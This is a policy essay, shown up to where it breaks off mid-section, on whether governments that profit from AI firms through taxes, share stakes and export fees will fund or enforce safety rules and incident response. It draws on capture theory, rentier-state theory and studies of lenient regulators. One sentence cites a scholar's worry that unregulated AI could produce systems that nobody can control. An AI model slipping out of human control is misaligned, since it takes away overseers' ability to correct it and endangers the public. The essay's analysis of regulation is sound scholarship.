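# Whether governments that profit from AI industries will fund or enforce safety rules and incident response

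## What governments gain from AI firms and what safety would ask of them

Governments collect money from the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They also decide which safety rules those companies must obey and who repairs the damage when a system causes harm. These two roles can conflict, a problem economists and lawyers have long studied in industries such as tobacco and nuclear power. It became a practical matter for AI in 2025, when the United States government took a stake in a leading chipmaker and began to ask for a share of the revenue from chip sales to China.

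The US Department of Commerce has both a financial interest in the AI industry and a role in its safety. It holds the federal government's shares in the chipmaker Intel, and its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses the sale of advanced chips to China. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), which tests AI models. The center's testers might find that a new model could guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's computers. If an official had the power to keep the model off the market until its developer fixed the fault, a six-month delay would reduce the developer's sales. It might also lower the price of chip shares, since investors value chipmakers partly on the demand they expect from AI, and the department whose staff found the fault would bear some of that loss.

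A *host government* is one in whose territory AI developers are based or do much of their business. The United States is a host government because it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and other *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California is also one, at the state level. *Fiscal dependence* is how much a government's revenue would fall if one industry shrank. A *public stake* is a government's shares in a company or its contractual share of the company's revenue. A government with enough other revenue can gain a great deal from an industry without depending on it. Governments can also depend heavily on an industry in which they own nothing.

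### Taxes on profits, pay and capital gains

Governments get the most cash from ordinary taxation, which requires no deal with anyone. Companies pay tax on their profits, employees on their wages, and investors on their gains when they sell shares. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, booked an income-tax charge of $11.6 billion for the three months to April 2026. The charge covers every country where Nvidia owes tax, so the US government's share is smaller, and because it is an accounting charge, the cash arrives later. At that pace, the charge would total about $46 billion a year. Even if the US government received all of it, that would be less than 1 per cent of federal revenue, which exceeds $5 trillion a year.

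California is more exposed because technology companies there pay many employees partly in shares, which the state taxes as income. When share prices rise, employers withhold more tax even if nobody gets a raise. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget, reported in *California Economy and Taxes* in November 2024 that withholding on this equity pay had grown notably in recent years. A year later, the Office connected the trend with AI, writing that large pay packages for AI researchers, together with gains on shares and stock options, were lifting income-tax receipts (quoted in CalTax, 2025).

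California's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the surge in AI share prices added about $11 billion to state tax collections, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). If all of that fell in the fiscal year 2025-26, it would be between 5 and 6 per cent of that year's personal income tax ($152.4 billion) and corporation tax ($45.3 billion) combined, based on figures in the Office's *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026). The estimate understates the industry's full contribution because it leaves out what AI firms and their staff would have paid without the surge. The sum is also volatile, because the richest 1 per cent of Californians pay nearly half of the state's income tax and their incomes move with the stock market.

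The Legislative Analyst's Office and the governor disagree about how much of this money the state can count on. The Office's *California's Fiscal Outlook* (2025) warned that it was not safe to bet on the AI boom lasting, but the governor's budget for 2026-27 assumed that the recent strength would continue. The budget's revenue estimate was almost $30 billion higher than the Office's over three fiscal years, according to the Office's comments, republished by YubaNet. In May 2026 the Office still expected income tax revenue to fall to $141.1 billion in 2027-28.

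That disagreement matters for safety because states partly choose how much they depend on AI revenue. A state that plans its spending around a boom has more to lose from anything that slows the boom than a state that saves the same money as a windfall. California was also facing a deficit of about $18 billion when the $11 billion estimate appeared, so the AI money was helping to cover a shortfall.

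### Shares

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 per cent stake for $8.9 billion. It had already promised the money. According to Intel's announcement, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy a further 5 per cent at $20 a share only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips, falls below 51 per cent. In return for its stake, the government also gave up its rights to reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants or share in the profits from them.

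The value of the government's Intel stake has swung widely. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) put it at about $61 billion at Intel's record close on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. In early July President Trump said the government had made 60 or 70 billion dollars in eight months. Based on the figures in TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), the shares were worth close to $25 billion by the end of November, a paper gain of about $16 billion. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government receives no money from the shares until it sells them. Selling the entire stake at the November price would bring in a one-time sum equal to about half of one per cent of a year's federal revenue.

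The government obtained these seemingly passive terms by less passive means. According to TechSpot, which cites court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel that its board could refuse, but that refusal "will have consequences" he could not predict. The board found the terms unattractive and approved them within days. Intel's lawyers respond that the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. In both accounts, the government's leverage came from money it could withhold. A government with that leverage can discipline a company without owning shares, but owning them gives it a reason to want the share price high.

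Intel, though, is not a frontier developer, so a safety rule for AI models would affect it only through demand for chips. Most of the other known federal holdings are even further removed from AI models. They include a rare-earth miner, a "golden share" in U.S. Steel and several quantum computing companies. Nobody seems sure how many holdings there are. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, counted more than 20 companies. Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, which relays an investigation by Fortune, gives figures for four agencies that add up to 32 positions, 17 of them at Commerce. No agency keeps a single list of all the holdings, and no federal budget document shows the rise in the Intel stake. About a third of the Intel shares remain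 in escrow until the company makes progress on a Pentagon chip programme.

The missing budget line is bad accounting, but it also means the government has hardly begun to depend on the money. No spending programme relies on the Intel gain. Any pressure to protect that gain is political, because a president who boasts of the profit would have to explain a loss.

Owning shares in a frontier developer would make a government's conflict of interest much more direct. *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026) noted that the United States was not known to own any by the summer of 2026, when talks about a stake in OpenAI were still at an early stage. Abu Dhabi's state-backed technology investment firm, MGX, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, according to The National, which did not report how much MGX invested. Abu Dhabi therefore gains if Anthropic grows, but it has no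 authority over what American regulators require of the company. Its stake would create a direct conflict only if the emirate had to judge Anthropic's products at home. It might also lobby Washington as an investor, which is a different and more familiar kind of pressure.

### Payments for permission to export

The US government has also asked for a share of revenue in return for a licence to sell. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of advanced chips to China on national-security grounds, including Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Fortune (2025) reported that in August the president confirmed the two companies would pay 15 per cent of their revenue from the Chinese sales, down from the 20 per cent he had first wanted.

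Very little money followed. In a filing later that month, quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said that officials had told it they expected 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences. Its H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's results, and 15 per cent of that is $7.5 million. TrendForce (2026) put AMD's MI308 sales to China at $390 million in the last quarter of 2025, with another $100 million planned for the following quarter. AMD's chief executive had said she was ready to pay, investingLive (2025) reported, and 15 per cent of the two amounts combined would be about $74 million. Legal scholars argued that the fee might breach the constitutional ban on federal export taxes.

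In January 2026 the US government put a tariff on chips more powerful than the H20 and the MI308. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) announced a 25 per cent duty on chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, with an exemption for chips that go into the American technology supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the H200. Under the licence conditions that Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists, the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States before they go on to China, so they incur import duty when they enter the country. Because the charge is formally on an import, it may avoid the objection to export taxes.

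For a while, this arrangement applied to more sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If the US government had collected 25 per cent of the price of every chip, it would have received $600 million, or roughly a hundredth of one per cent of its annual revenue. The true figure is probably lower, because the H200 accounted for only part of the sales. Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to favour Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

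This history gives some reason to suspect that the government lifted a security restriction for a fee, since it imposed the ban first and attached the fee when it allowed sales. The administration's own account is that controlled sales strengthen American technology against its Chinese rivals, and Nvidia had lobbied on the same ground for months. The administration's later actions also count against the suspicion. On the day before Nvidia's announcement, it tightened its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and moved to limit sales to data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, even though it had a revenue interest in the trade. But that interest was so small by then that the episode doesn't show how the administration would have acted with a large one.

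### Investment, jobs and strategic advantage

Factories and data centres bring a host country wages and construction work, and give its government investment to announce. Jacobs reports in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that Nvidia has pledged to spend $500 billion over four years on manufacturing and design in the United States, and that TSMC plans more than $165 billion of projects in Arizona. This is promised private spending. Public revenue would come later, from taxes on the resulting pay and profits, and only if the companies keep their word. The promises are already useful in bargaining, because President Trump has repeatedly said that companies that invest in American chip factories could escape tariffs that might otherwise run as high as 100 per cent.

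Governments also gain military and diplomatic advantage from AI firms, which revenue figures don't capture and which may matter more than all the other benefits. The White House describes semiconductors as essential to the country's economic, industrial and military strength. The National reports that the president opposes AI regulation, arguing that it would put the United States at a disadvantage against China. The Pentagon is also a customer with its own demands. Huddleston and DeHaven write that the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company refused to change its product to suit the military. The administration denies unlawful retaliation.

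The strategic motive makes it harder to study how revenue affects regulation. A host government that declines to regulate AI may be protecting its revenue from the industry, but it may also fear falling behind China, or its officials may dislike regulating any industry. Showing that public profit causes leniency requires cases in which the profit differs and the other motives stay roughly the same.

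### Passing a rule, enforcing it and paying for the response

Governments can also be lenient in their safety rules, enforcement or incident response. A *safety rule* is a binding duty on developers meant to prevent or limit harm from AI systems. The agreement that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't meet this definition because it binds companies only morally. It encourages them to set up internal controls and work with an outside auditor. *Enforcement* means inspecting, ordering changes, fining, or blocking a product under a safety rule. *Incident response* means detecting, reporting, containing, investigating and repairing harm after an AI system has caused it or nearly caused it.

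A government can do any one of these without the others, because different bodies decide on them at different times and from different budgets. For example, a law may require developers to report serious incidents within three days. The legislature passes it once, which costs the treasury almost nothing, and its members can campaign on it. An agency then needs money every year for staff who can read a developer's logs and tell serious incidents from trivial ones. Without that staff, the law remains in force, but nobody reads the reports and the developer's behavior is largely unchanged.

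The chip licences show that written conditions still have to be checked. Nvidia's shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity it sold to American customers for domestic use, a limit that holds only if an official counts the shipments. The Chinese buyers also had to follow screening procedures, which works only if somebody looks at what they do. A government may also fund an incident response team to contain AI failures without ever having passed a safety rule.

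The government that profits from AI firms also doesn't always have the power to act. California collects the income tax and can pass its own safety laws, but it has no say over chip exports. The federal government holds the Intel shares and issues the export licences. Iqbal points out that even within one government, commerce and defence departments can pursue different mandates. California tax officials who worry about next year's receipts may never meet the people who would enforce a safety rule.

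The ways governments gain from AI firms probably affect the three tasks unevenly. A government that depends on tax revenue from the industry has a reason to resist rules that would shrink it, but most proposed duties would not. A reporting requirement could hardly change California's income tax revenue, while a six-month halt on new models might. A government's shares in a company matter more during enforcement, because an order to withdraw a product targets that company and investors can react within the hour. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would cut the value of a company the government partly owns. They reason from incentives, cite no actual case, and favor light regulation anyway. Iqbal suggests that agencies might treat a part-owned company more cautiously, or might treat it more harshly because public ownership raises the standard of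 accountability.

Incident response differs from both because the government itself pays for it. A government short of money has a reason to underfund a team that may sit idle for years. But one that owns shares in AI firms also has some reason to spend, since containing an incident quickly protects the value of those shares as well as the public. Such a government might therefore pay readily for incident response even if it is slow to block a product.

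## What theory predicts

Economists and political scientists have found several reasons why a government might be lenient towards an industry it profits from, and a few why it might not. Most of these come from work on trucking, oil states and absolute monarchies. Some of the reasons for leniency don't depend on public revenue, so a government could be lenient towards AI developers even if it earned nothing from them.

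### Capture by the regulated industry

*Regulatory capture* is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates rather than the public. People usually trace the idea to the Chicago economist George Stigler, but Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in his famous paper on the subject.

Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), began with the government's power to coerce, which no company has. A government can tax, ban and license, and an industry can profit if those powers are used in its favour. In return, the industry has to give a political party the votes and resources it needs. Companies can supply both through donations, fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

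In Stigler's argument, it makes sense for voters to stay ignorant of the favours an industry receives. A voter who loses a few dollars a year from a favour would spend more than that finding out about it, and she gets one vote every few years to cover hundreds of issues. A legislator who refuses ten large industries their favours will face ten determined opponents at the next election, while the public he protected hardly notices. Stigler took part of this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), an online economics magazine. Olson had argued that a compact group organises more easily than a large, scattered one.

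The premises of capture theory fit AI fairly well. A safety rule might cost each of the handful of frontier developers a great deal. The benefit is spread over millions of people, most of whom will never know that the rule spared them an incident. They are even less likely to know whether an inspector followed up a report, so capture should affect enforcement more than the passing of laws.

Stigler's own evidence included something close to a safety rule. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which could damage the roads. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel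 trucks. The influence of the railways was clearest in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains, even though the same load does the same damage to the road in either case. Road quality did affect the limits, however, so they still partly reflected the public interest.

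Regulatory capture need not produce lax rules. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer protection from new rivals to cash, because newcomers would share in a subsidy. The economist Sam Peltzman refined the theory in 1976. In his version, politicians weigh an industry's support against the opposition its gains provoke among consumers, so the industry seldom gets everything it wants. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his later point that rules which improve health or safety can also favour large firms. Big drug companies can afford the trials that American regulators require more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed after the costly financial reforms of 2010.

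Dickinson (2026) likewise argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the largest technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to restrain them, and he would rather leave AI to courts and existing law. On this view, a captured government might pass a demanding testing requirement that leading developers can meet but start-ups can't. Politics doesn't always favour the largest firms, though. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners a quota equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Stigler's explanation was that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

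Capture theory is easy to overstate. In his best-known sentence, Stigler claimed that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", and ProMarket lists this claim as the first of five weaknesses in his paper. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economists' version of capture the most promising account available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. Stigler reported poor results when he tried to explain why some states licensed barbers, dentists and other occupations earlier than others. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

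For AI, it matters most whom the industry pays. In Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, an industry pays parties and politicians, and the treasury need not receive anything. Public revenue gives a government another reason to be lenient, but if governments that earn nothing from AI developers were as lenient as those that earn a lot, capture would be a better explanation than revenue.

### Companies that can move

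*Regulatory competition* means that governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms that could move elsewhere, because a government that regulates only one part of a connected market loses business to the rest. The threat of departure can restrain a government even if no one lobbies it. Stigler touched on this mechanism when he asked why some professions never obtained licences that would keep out competitors. If the junior executives of one state organised to raise their salaries, he reasoned, employers would recruit in another state. He found that occupations with a national market, such as engineering and college teaching, had no licensing or only partial licensing.

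The possibility that a developer will move abroad weakens a safety rule only if the developer can afford to move, another government offers it easier terms, and moving frees it from the rule. The last condition often fails because a state can apply its rule to every company that sells to customers in its territory, wherever the company has its offices. To escape the rule, a developer would then have to give up those customers, which is a much larger sacrifice than moving its headquarters. Governments with large markets can therefore regulate more freely than those with small ones. Rules on training models are more vulnerable to relocation, since a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another.

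Governments can't easily tell a real threat to leave from a bluff. In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that developers might have to relocate overseas if it did not meet their need for energy, and that authoritarian regimes were already courting American AI companies. The warning was about energy, but a company could make the same argument about safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes that submission and cites a 2023 news report that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its regulations proved too harsh. According to Abiri, Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold expect countries to end up with largely different AI rules that occasionally converge, and they warn of a race to the bottom.

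Regulatory competition gives a government a reason to be lenient only if it would lose something valuable if a company left, such as tax revenue, jobs or prestige. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a state like California, which collects noticeable revenue from AI, than to a government that would lose little.

### Rulers who live off one industry

Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens. Their basic claim is that rulers serve whoever pays them. A government that taxes wages has reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax, while one that sells oil needs only enough roads and workers to get the oil to the port.

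Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people produce income for them and can threaten their power by voting or rebelling. They expect AI systems to do more and more of the work that people now do for pay. Tax revenue would then come from AI companies and the businesses that use their systems, and a government would gain little by investing in its citizens. A state that taxed AI heavily to support people who had lost their jobs could fall behind states that did not.

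Drago and Laine would also see it as a warning sign that this is happening if other countries' budgets came to resemble those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of revenue in 2022 across the members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries.

Their argument concerns schools, wages and welfare, so applying it to safety enforcement requires a further inference. If most revenue came from AI companies, an incident that injured ordinary people would cost the treasury less than it does today, because those people would be paying little tax. A rule that cut developers' sales would cost it more. Both changes would weaken the government's financial incentive to enforce rules that prevent harm.

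Rentier states vary greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, each long ruled by a single autocrat and each with resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by how much each ruler feared revolt. Norway, which had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, has spread its wealth widely and also enforces strict safety rules offshore. Institutions evidently still have a large effect on how a government that depends on one industry behaves.

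The other difficulty is that the premise about revenue has not yet come true. Even in California, much of the tax revenue from AI still comes from personal income tax. The intelligence curse is a forecast of what governments will do if AI replaces most labour, so it can't explain how they treat developers now.

### Rivalry between countries

Politicians more often defend leniency by pointing to a rival country than to the budget. Abiri, a law professor in China, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for their belief that a country should drop safety oversight so that its developers reach the most powerful AI first, then write the rules from a position of strength. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a hearing in 2025 by saying that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Abiri sees a similar logic in Beijing, although the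 evidence is more circumstantial because China's government debates policy in private. In its July 2023 rules for generative AI, the government dropped a draft requirement that every such service obtain a licence in advance, but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

Giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, if the rules slow developers down, and if a country is safer when it races ahead without them. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in the thirteen months to early 2025, so he doubts that deregulation can extend a lead by more than a few months. He argues that clear rules can speed up development because they reduce uncertainty. He also thinks that unregulated AI would threaten security by helping hostile states spread disinformation,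 helping small groups build biological weapons, and eventually producing systems that nobody can control.

His security argument seems the most persuasive, since an insecure model endangers the country that built it whatever its rivals do. Even so, a government could reply that its own rules do nothing about a dangerous model built abroad. A closing gap suggests that no lead is safe, but a government that sees a rival just behind it may feel more pressure to hurry. He acknowledges that much of the research on whether rules hold back innovation concerns environmental regulation. Reviews of that research find small effects on competitiveness, but a six-month delay to a new AI model is a different kind of burden from a pollution limit.

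Rivalry could leave two countries worse off than if both had kept their rules, because each gains by deregulating whatever the other does. Only an agreement between them could then solve the problem. But Abiri claims that deregulation fails to achieve even its own aims, which would mean that a country gains by keeping its rules even if the other drops them. He argues that governments deregulate anyway because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories, an explanation similar to capture.

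### Rulers who share in the losses

Stigler drew on Olson's work on lobbying, but Olson also made the best argument against expecting governments to be lenient with industries they profit from. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) recalled reading about an Italian villager who preferred monarchy because a king owns his country and will fix its problems, as a homeowner repairs faulty wiring. Olson supported democracy but thought the villager's argument had some merit.

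Olson explained this with a story about bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. If he settles down and robs the same people every year, he gains more by taking only part of their income, so that they keep producing, and by protecting them from other thieves. He then has what Olson called an *encompassing interest*, a share in the whole economy large enough that he loses when it is damaged.

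The larger a ruler's share of national income, the more he will spend on public goods. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will spend a dollar on a public good, such as order or a road, only if it raises national income by at least three dollars. That leaves many worthwhile projects undone, but it is far better than nothing. Olson applied the same rule to a typical American lobby, which represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity. Such a group has no reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what the group gains.

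The same reasoning yields opposite predictions for an industry and a treasury. An AI developer gains from a weak rule and bears little of the harm to hospitals, banks and shops. The treasury taxes all of them, so it loses revenue when they are harmed. A majority of citizens has a still broader interest, because its members earn incomes as well as controlling the taxes. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a majority which earns a large enough share of the country's income would provide public goods at the ideal level, even if it cared only about itself.

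Accidents can also frighten away customers. If an AI system caused deaths in one hospital, other hospitals might cancel their contracts, including those with developers that had done nothing wrong. The careless developer would ignore its rivals' losses when deciding how much to spend on safety. A government that taxed every developer would lose revenue from all of them, so it might want more safety than any single company would choose. A government that owned shares in just one developer would have a narrower interest, and might even profit from a rival's disaster. But the threat of lost sales encourages safety only if customers can see the harm and trace it to the product. It does little to protect people who were never customers, such as the victims of fraud committed with an AI system.

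Governments also pay for disasters. After a serious incident, the state has to restore public services and treat the injured, and it loses tax revenue while businesses are closed. If the damage exceeds what the developer owns, the company can go bankrupt and leave the victims and the public to pay the rest. The state is then in the position of an insurer, which gives it a financial reason to want precautions. That reason is weaker if the victims live abroad, or if the government leaves them to bear their own losses. A host government can tax profits from customers all over the world while much of the harm falls in other countries.

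Olson warned that a king who expects to lose his throne next year will seize whatever he can now, like a roving bandit. He conceded that elected leaders may have even shorter terms, but he thought that secure courts and laws made up for much of this in a democracy. Courts protect property and contracts, but they can't make a minister care about an accident that may happen under her successor.

### A worked illustration

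The arguments about money pull in opposite directions, and an illustration with invented figures makes it easier to see which way a government would go. Suppose that a safety rule costs developers $10 billion a year in profit and averts $12 billion a year of expected harm, which means the damage from each possible incident multiplied by its probability. The rule leaves society $2 billion better off. A government that thinks only of its own finances makes a different comparison. It enforces the rule if

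share of harm × $12 billion > share of profit × $10 billion.

If the government bears 30 per cent of the harm, or $3.6 billion, and taxes profits at 21 per cent, the US federal rate, it enforces the rule because doing so costs it only $2.1 billion in revenue. If it also owns 5 per cent of the developers, it loses about $0.4 billion more, which is its share of the $7.9 billion fall in their after-tax profits. Its total loss of about $2.5 billion is still below $3.6 billion, so it still enforces. With a 50 per cent stake, the size that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, the loss rises to about $6.05 billion, and the government stops enforcing a rule that benefits society. It stops once its stake exceeds about 19 per cent.

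If the government with the 50 per cent stake bore 60 per cent of the harm instead of 30, its share would be $7.2 billion and it would enforce the rule. The table shows how much harm other rules that cost developers $10 billion would have to avert before each government enforced them. The right threshold for society as a whole is always $10 billion.

| What the government collects | Revenue it loses | Harm the rule must avert if the government bears 30% | Harm the rule must avert if the government bears 60% |
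|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | Any amount | Any amount |
| 21% tax | $2.1 billion | $7.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 21% tax and a 5% stake | $2.5 billion | $8.3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 21% tax and a 50% stake | $6.05 billion | $20.2 billion | $10.1 billion |

In this example, a government is lenient because its share of the profit exceeds its share of the harm. The government with the 50 per cent stake receives 60.5 per cent of the profit through its tax and shares together, so it would make almost exactly the right decisions if it also bore 60 per cent of the harm.

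The mismatch can also make a government too strict. A government that collects nothing from developers would enforce a rule that cost them $10 billion and prevented only $1 billion of harm, as long as some of that harm fell on it. Even the government with an ordinary profit tax would enforce an equally costly rule that prevented $8 billion of harm, though society would lose $2 billion on net. Many countries tax little AI profit but could still be harmed by AI incidents, so their calls for strict rules may be as self-interested as a host government's resistance to them.

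Olson's rule about public goods applies directly to incident response because the government itself pays for it. A government that bears 30 per cent of the harm would stop spending once another dollar would avert less than about $3.33 of harm, and one that bears 60 per cent would stop at about $1.67. Both would spend too little, although owning shares in developers might reduce the shortfall.

### What the illustration leaves out

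The comparison leaves out the profit developers lose when an accident scares customers away. Suppose the rule prevents $5 billion a year of these losses as well as the $12 billion of harm. The net cost to developers is then only $5 billion. The government with the 50 per cent stake loses about $3 billion of revenue, less than the $3.6 billion of harm it feels, so it goes back to enforcing the rule.

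Competition from abroad can lead a government to give up a rule it would otherwise keep. Suppose that developers earn $100 billion a year in the country and might leave because of the rule. The government whose only stake is the 21 per cent tax loses $2.1 billion if they stay and $21 billion if they go. A one-in-ten chance of departure raises its expected loss to about $4 billion, which is more than the harm the rule would avoid. It would then give up the rule even though it owns no shares in the developers. Military rivalry might make it even less willing to keep the rule.

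The comparison also leaves out jobs and votes. When developers shrink, a state that taxes wages and share gains loses that revenue as well as its share of company profits. Laid-off employees and victims of incidents also vote. A government that expects voters to punish it for a disaster may act as if it bore far more of the harm than falls on its budget. That is more likely after a dramatic failure with an obvious culprit than after years of scattered fraud.

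Expected harm is a poor guide to how officials treat rare catastrophes. An expected harm of $12 billion a year could come from steady damage of about that amount or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $12 trillion. In the second case, the chance of no disaster during a four-year term is above 99 per cent, so an official who relaxed the rule would probably leave office with higher revenue and no disaster to explain. If the disaster did happen, the treasury's 30 per cent share of the damage would be $3.6 trillion, most of a year's revenue for the US government, but the loss would come too late to influence the decision.

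Finally, the officials who make these decisions have interests of their own. A regulator might hope for a job with a developer, or a minister might own its shares. Stigler suspected that industries repay powerful legislators through ordinary business. He thought this helped to explain why so many politicians are lawyers, since any company can hire a congressman's law firm without offering him a bribe. An official with such interests might relax a rule even when enforcing it would benefit the treasury.

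## Statistical studies of lenient enforcement

A company may have a clean inspection record because it is safe or because its inspectors did not look carefully. To measure leniency, researchers have to compare two regulators' judgments of the same company, or two groups of companies that should have similar records. Economists and political scientists have made such comparisons for American power plants, hospitals, water utilities and banks, and for Chinese mines and factories. Most found that regulators were easier on firms that had ties to a government or mattered to the local economy, but showing that public revenue was the reason is much harder.

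### Plants and utilities that governments own

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities subject to the same American environmental laws. They used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011 for the Clean Air Act, and on 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013 for the Safe Drinking Water Act. Governments owned about a tenth of the power plants, almost a fifth of the hospitals and nearly nine-tenths of the utilities. Public and private hospitals do much the same work, so a difference in their records is more likely to reflect ownership than a difference between the records of a town's incinerator and a company's aluminium smelter would be.

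The public facilities broke the rules more often than the private ones. A public power plant or hospital was about 9 per cent more likely than a similar private one to be out of compliance in a given year, and about 20 per cent more likely to be a "high-priority violator", a category for serious and often persistent offenders. About 5 per cent of all the plants and hospitals were in that category, so the 20 per cent difference is roughly one percentage point. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations than private ones, such as too much of a contaminant in the water, and 29 per cent more monitoring violations, such as missed samples.

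The evidence that regulators punished public offenders less is weaker. Regulators were about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public plant or hospital that had broken the law than a private one. But they were almost equally likely to impose some kind of sanction on public and private offenders, and the gap in formal action against water utilities was only about 3 percentage points. Konisky and Teodoro argue that this last gap is still meaningful because their data cover nearly every utility of that size. Full coverage removes sampling error, but whether a regulator acts against a particular utility in a particular year still depends partly on chance. A gap at least that large would appear nearly one time in five even if ownership made no difference.

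The main weakness of the comparison is that public and private facilities may differ in more than ownership. Public hospitals may serve poorer areas, and public utilities may operate where no company wants to. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for local incomes, poverty, unemployment and race, but county averages don't reflect the condition of a particular plant. When they included every type of facility that must report under the Clean Air Act, public facilities still had worse records, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems, published by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec in 2008, concluded that public and private systems complied about equally well. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its results do contain several differences and broadly agree with their own after allowing for the different methods.

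Even if the leniency is real, it probably has little to do with public profit. Local governments owned 87 per cent of the public power plants and an even larger share of the public water utilities, while the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the states regulated them. An official who spared a town's utility a fine was therefore usually protecting another government's budget. Konisky and Teodoro give political reasons for the leniency. A fine on a public utility falls on the residents the regulator is supposed to protect, nobody can shut down a town's only water supply, and public managers often have allies who can get a penalty overturned.

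If a government owns 10 per cent of a company and fines it, the government collects the whole fine and loses about a tenth of it as a shareholder, so the shares give it little reason to waive the fine. The shares give it more reason to avoid ordering the company to withdraw a product, because the government would bear about a tenth of the loss and collect nothing.

### The same bank under two supervisors

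Banks provide a much better test because researchers can compare how different regulators treat the same company. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied American banks with state charters from 1996 to 2010. Each bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under rules that followed the Riegle Act of 1994, the two supervisors take turns examining the bank, every 12 months or every 18 for smaller banks. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year.

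The examiners review the bank's loans and accounts, meet its managers and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. State and federal examiners use the same scale, called CAMELS after the initials of its six components. A bad rating can raise the premium a bank pays for deposit insurance, and regulators consult the rating when a bank wants to merge or open branches.

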